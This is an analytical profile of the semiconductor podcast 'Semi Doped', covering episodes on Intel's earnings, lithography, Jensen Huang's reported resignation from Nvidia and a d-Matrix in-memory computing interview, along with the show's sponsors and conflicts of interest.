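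### News talks and masterclasses

Most episodes are conversations about the week's news. On November 9, Sekar and Lyons discussed why Intel's shares had fallen nearly 30% in a day after the company reported a strong quarter. They gave three reasons for its weak outlook:

- Rising memory prices were hurting sales of PCs.
- Intel could not get enough substrates, the bases on which chips are mounted, to build all the server processors it could sell.
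- An accident at its Fab 28 factory in Israel had disrupted the supply of chiplets, the small chips that make up a larger processor.

The hosts then debated how much of this was bad luck and how much was bad planning. The accident was hard to foresee, but whether the substrate shortage was bad planning depended partly on whether Intel should have expected AI agents to increase demand for server processors. In another episode in April, they had asked whether Intel was "finally back".

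A "masterclass" episode teaches one subject from the beginning. The lithography masterclass of May 22 lasts just over an hour and covers chipmakers' move from 193-nanometer light to 13.5-nanometer EUV light, which ASML's machines produce by blasting falling droplets of tin. Sekar and Lyons used a football field to explain multi-patterning, in which a factory prints one dense layer in several passes because its light is too coarse to do it in one. They ended with two startups that hope to make lithography cheaper. xLight would move the light source out of the machine and sell light as a service, and Substrate would use X-rays instead of EUV.

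That episode's reading list includes three *Chipstrat* articles and one by Sekar on X-ray lithography, so the hosts were partly reusing research they had already published.

### The day Jensen Huang resigned

Nvidia reportedly announced on November 12, 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (Barrett, 2026) described him as the co-founder who had built the company into the engine of the AI boom. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he left after a two-week scandal.

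Sekar and Lyons recorded a 31-minute episode two hours after the news broke. They argued that a board's first duty is governance, not shareholder value, so it must remove even a founder who breaks company rules. If it kept him, they said, employees would conclude that lying and rule-breaking were acceptable. They also rejected the pressure of the job as an excuse because they saw it as the reason for strict rules.

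They separate governance from shareholder value too sharply. Directors of American companies owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a board may enforce its rules because a scandal threatens the company's value. Nvidia's shares were down more than 11% before the market opened that morning. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason for the resignation and did not describe it as forced.

The hosts' views on who might succeed Huang were better supported. He had about 60 people reporting directly to him, which they thought no successor could copy, and he had dominated Nvidia's public appearances so much that few outsiders knew his deputies. They considered Ian Buck the only plausible candidate inside the company and Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm and a former Nvidia employee, a credible one from outside. They thought Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, would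 do better to stay there and compete aggressively with Nvidia.

Nvidia's board made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and said it was starting a search. That fits the hosts' claim that Nvidia had no succession plan, but does not prove it, since boards seldom publish such plans. The hosts feared that, in the long term, Nvidia would drift toward the managerial style they blamed for holding back Intel.

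### The d-Matrix interview

Sekar's engineering background matters more in the interviews he leads himself. Early in 2026, Sekar and Lyons released two of these, one with Val Bercovici of the storage company WEKA and one with Wayne Nelms of Ornn, which is developing a financial exchange for computing power. The most technical one in the autumn was a 75-minute conversation with Sudeep Bhoja of d-Matrix, released on November 5. Bhoja is the startup's co-founder and chief technical officer, and he earlier worked on data-center links at Inphi and Broadcom, according to Purdue University's *Sudeep Bhoja*. Investors valued d-Matrix at $2 billion in November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

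The company builds chips for inference, which requires reading a model's parameters from memory again for each new token. HotHardware describes this stage as limited entirely by memory bandwidth, so extra computing power does not speed it up. Moving the data also uses most of the energy. Bhoja said a calculation takes femtojoules, while fetching each bit from memory takes picojoules, about a thousand times as much.

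In-memory computing avoids much of this traffic by doing the multiplication where the parameters are stored. The simplest analog version uses Ohm's law:

I = G × V

A memory cell's conductance (G) represents a parameter, the voltage (V) represents the input, and the current (I) is their product. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, which gives the sum that a neural network needs. The d-Matrix design used electric charge instead of current, but it also had to convert the analog total back into a digital number.

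d-Matrix's first chip, Nighthawk, failed at this step, and about seven minutes of the interview were about why. Bhoja said the chip could not keep its running totals accurate to 32 bits. *Transforming AI*, an earlier company account, says engineers struggled to fit a converter onto the wire of every memory column. The two explanations are compatible. The company used single-slope converters, which count upward until a rising voltage matches the signal. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of steps, so 8 bits take 256 steps and 16 bits take 65,536. Getting both speed and precision requires a different and usually larger converter, and there was no room for one.

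The company's next product, Corsair, does the arithmetic digitally within SRAM. Its successor, Raptor, places a logic chip on top of a DRAM chip. DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and holds much more data in the same area than SRAM does.

Nine minutes of the interview were about whether the logic or the DRAM should go on top. Heat leaves through the top of the package and power enters from below. With the logic on top, its heat goes straight to the cooling plate, but its current has to pass through the DRAM. A chip that uses 300 watts at 0.8 volts draws 375 amperes. If the path through the DRAM had a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm, the chip would lose 37.5 millivolts, nearly 5% of its supply voltage. With the DRAM on top, the logic's heat would pass through it on the way to the cooling plate, and hot DRAM loses its charge faster. d-Matrix said in a conference talk covered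 by ServeTheHome that, with logic on top of a single DRAM layer, liquid cooling can keep the memory below 100°C if the stack produces no more than half a watt per square millimeter.

This is the same problem of large currents at low voltages that Sekar had discussed in his power episode. The published notes list the topics and Bhoja's answers but not Sekar's questions, so it is unclear how hard he pressed Bhoja. The topics suggest he wanted to know what had gone wrong and the trade-offs in each design.

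The notes are less careful with the company's numbers, several of which they repeat as "key takeaways":

| Claim in the episode notes | Check |
|---|---|
| Corsair's 150 terabytes per second is over 8 times the 18 of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU | Nvidia's figure for its B200, a Blackwell GPU, is about 8, so the ratio is nearer 19 |
| Raptor has 16 times the capacity of the SRAM design and "retained SRAM bandwidth" | The notes give Raptor about 100 terabytes per second, a third less than Corsair |
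| A rack of 144 Raptor packages holds 2.3 terabytes | At the stated 32 gigabytes each, it would hold 4.6 |
| Raptor uses 0.37 picojoules per bit, against 5 for HBM4 with a GPU | The company's own range for HBM4 systems is 2.5 to 5 |

The first discrepancy makes d-Matrix look worse, and someone may have swapped the ratio and the bandwidth. The comparison is also between memory inside one chip and memory beside another. Corsair must have only 2 gigabytes inside the chip, since Raptor's 32 gigabytes are 16 times as much. The rack figures would agree if the 32 gigabytes belonged to a pair of packages. These may be errors in the notes that neither man made on air. The notes for the Intel episode are also inconsistent, with a fall of nearly 30% in the description and 35% in a chapter title.

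The energy claim matters most, because it determines whether such a fast memory is practical. Power is bandwidth times energy per bit:

P = B × E

At 100 terabytes (800 trillion bits) per second, Raptor's memory traffic would use about 300 watts. The same traffic over HBM4 would use 2,000 watts at 2.5 picojoules per bit, or 4,000 at 5. Raptor's advantage is between about 7 and 14 times, so the "over 10x" in the notes is true only toward the upper end of that range. Raptor's figure looks sound, since Bhoja's slides for a 2026 workshop at Stanford University give 0.35 picojoules per bit, demonstrated in silicon. But all these numbers come from d-Matrix, and the HBM4 range includes energy used elsewhere on the chip. If Raptor's figure covers only the connection between its two layers, the real gap is smaller.

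### Growth and the daily newsletter

*Semi Doped* had 59 episodes by mid-November 2026. The hosts have kept up a steady output, but they have not sped up.

| Latest episode in the count | Total episodes | Average per week since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| March 13 | 15 | 1.6 |
| April 24 | 25 | 1.7 |
| May 22 | 30 | 1.3 |
| November 12 | 59 | 1.2 |

Sekar's move to full-time work therefore did not lead to more frequent episodes. He may have spent the extra time on a free daily newsletter under the podcast's name. Sekar and Lyons advertised it in the May 8 episode notes but not the May 4 ones, so it probably started that week. They also use it to announce new episodes.

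These figures measure the hosts' output, not the size of their audience. The sources don't include download or subscriber numbers, and the show's 17 five-star ratings on Apple Podcasts, its only ratings there as of about June, are too few to indicate how many people listen. A specialist audience can be valuable even if it is small. In April, Sekar and Lyons discussed OpenAI's purchase of the technology talk show TBPN in an episode they titled "$300M for 70K Viewers", or about $4,300 a viewer.

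### Sponsors and guests

The episode notes from April and May list no sponsors. By late October, Crusoe was sponsoring the show, and by November 5, Meter was too. Crusoe rents out computing power for AI and advertises a service, priced per token, that adapts open models to a customer's data. Meter builds and runs data-center networks with its own switches.

Both companies sell into the market the hosts analyze. Crusoe gains when listeners believe demand for AI computing will last, and Meter's switches compete with those of established suppliers such as Arista, whose business Sekar discussed in March. The notes clearly identify the sponsors. But one Crusoe advertisement sounds like an interview and makes a host part of the sales pitch. It describes how "we sat down with Crusoe's product team" and Lyons asked what the company would do with his data.

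The guests create a different conflict of interest, because hosts who want executives to keep coming have a reason to be gentle with them. Guests have included people from Microsoft, Meta, Intel and several startups. Omer Keilaf runs Innoviz, a publicly traded maker of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. He argued in his January interview that his competitors were already out of the race, and any listener could have bought Innoviz shares because of that claim.

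The podcast's coverage of Intel is a partial test of the hosts' independence. On October 28, Lyons interviewed the Intel engineer Ravi Mahajan about EMIB, a packaging method that the episode notes described as a core advantage. Twelve days later, the earnings episode had chapters titled "The IDM Model's Failure" and "Packaging as a Hope Story". An IDM, or integrated device manufacturer, is a company like Intel that both designs and makes its chips. The interview evidently did not stop the hosts from criticizing Intel. A private startup such as d-Matrix publishes no quarterly results that might prompt a similar second look.

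Some guests don't sell chips. For an October 30 episode on Marvell's possible purchase of the laser maker Lumentum, Sekar and Lyons invited two analysts from the research firm Cignal AI, who pointed out that the deal would make Marvell a competitor of its own customers.

Sekar has been more open about conflicts of interest in his writing. In *How d-Matrix's In-Memory Compute Tackles AI Inference Economics*, a newsletter article from late 2025, he stated that d-Matrix had not paid him, that he had no investment in it, that he had used only public information and that the opinions were not those of any past, present or future employer. He also disclosed that he had asked d-Matrix to check the draft for errors but made the editorial decisions himself. By then he was addressing the newsletter to "investors and professionals".

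The notes for the d-Matrix interview a year later contain no such statement, although Sekar may have made one on air. Sekar and Lyons labeled their February episode on optics shares "Not investment advice," but the notes for the five episodes from October 28 to November 12 have no similar warning. Neither host appears to have publicly addressed how sponsors or guests might influence the show.
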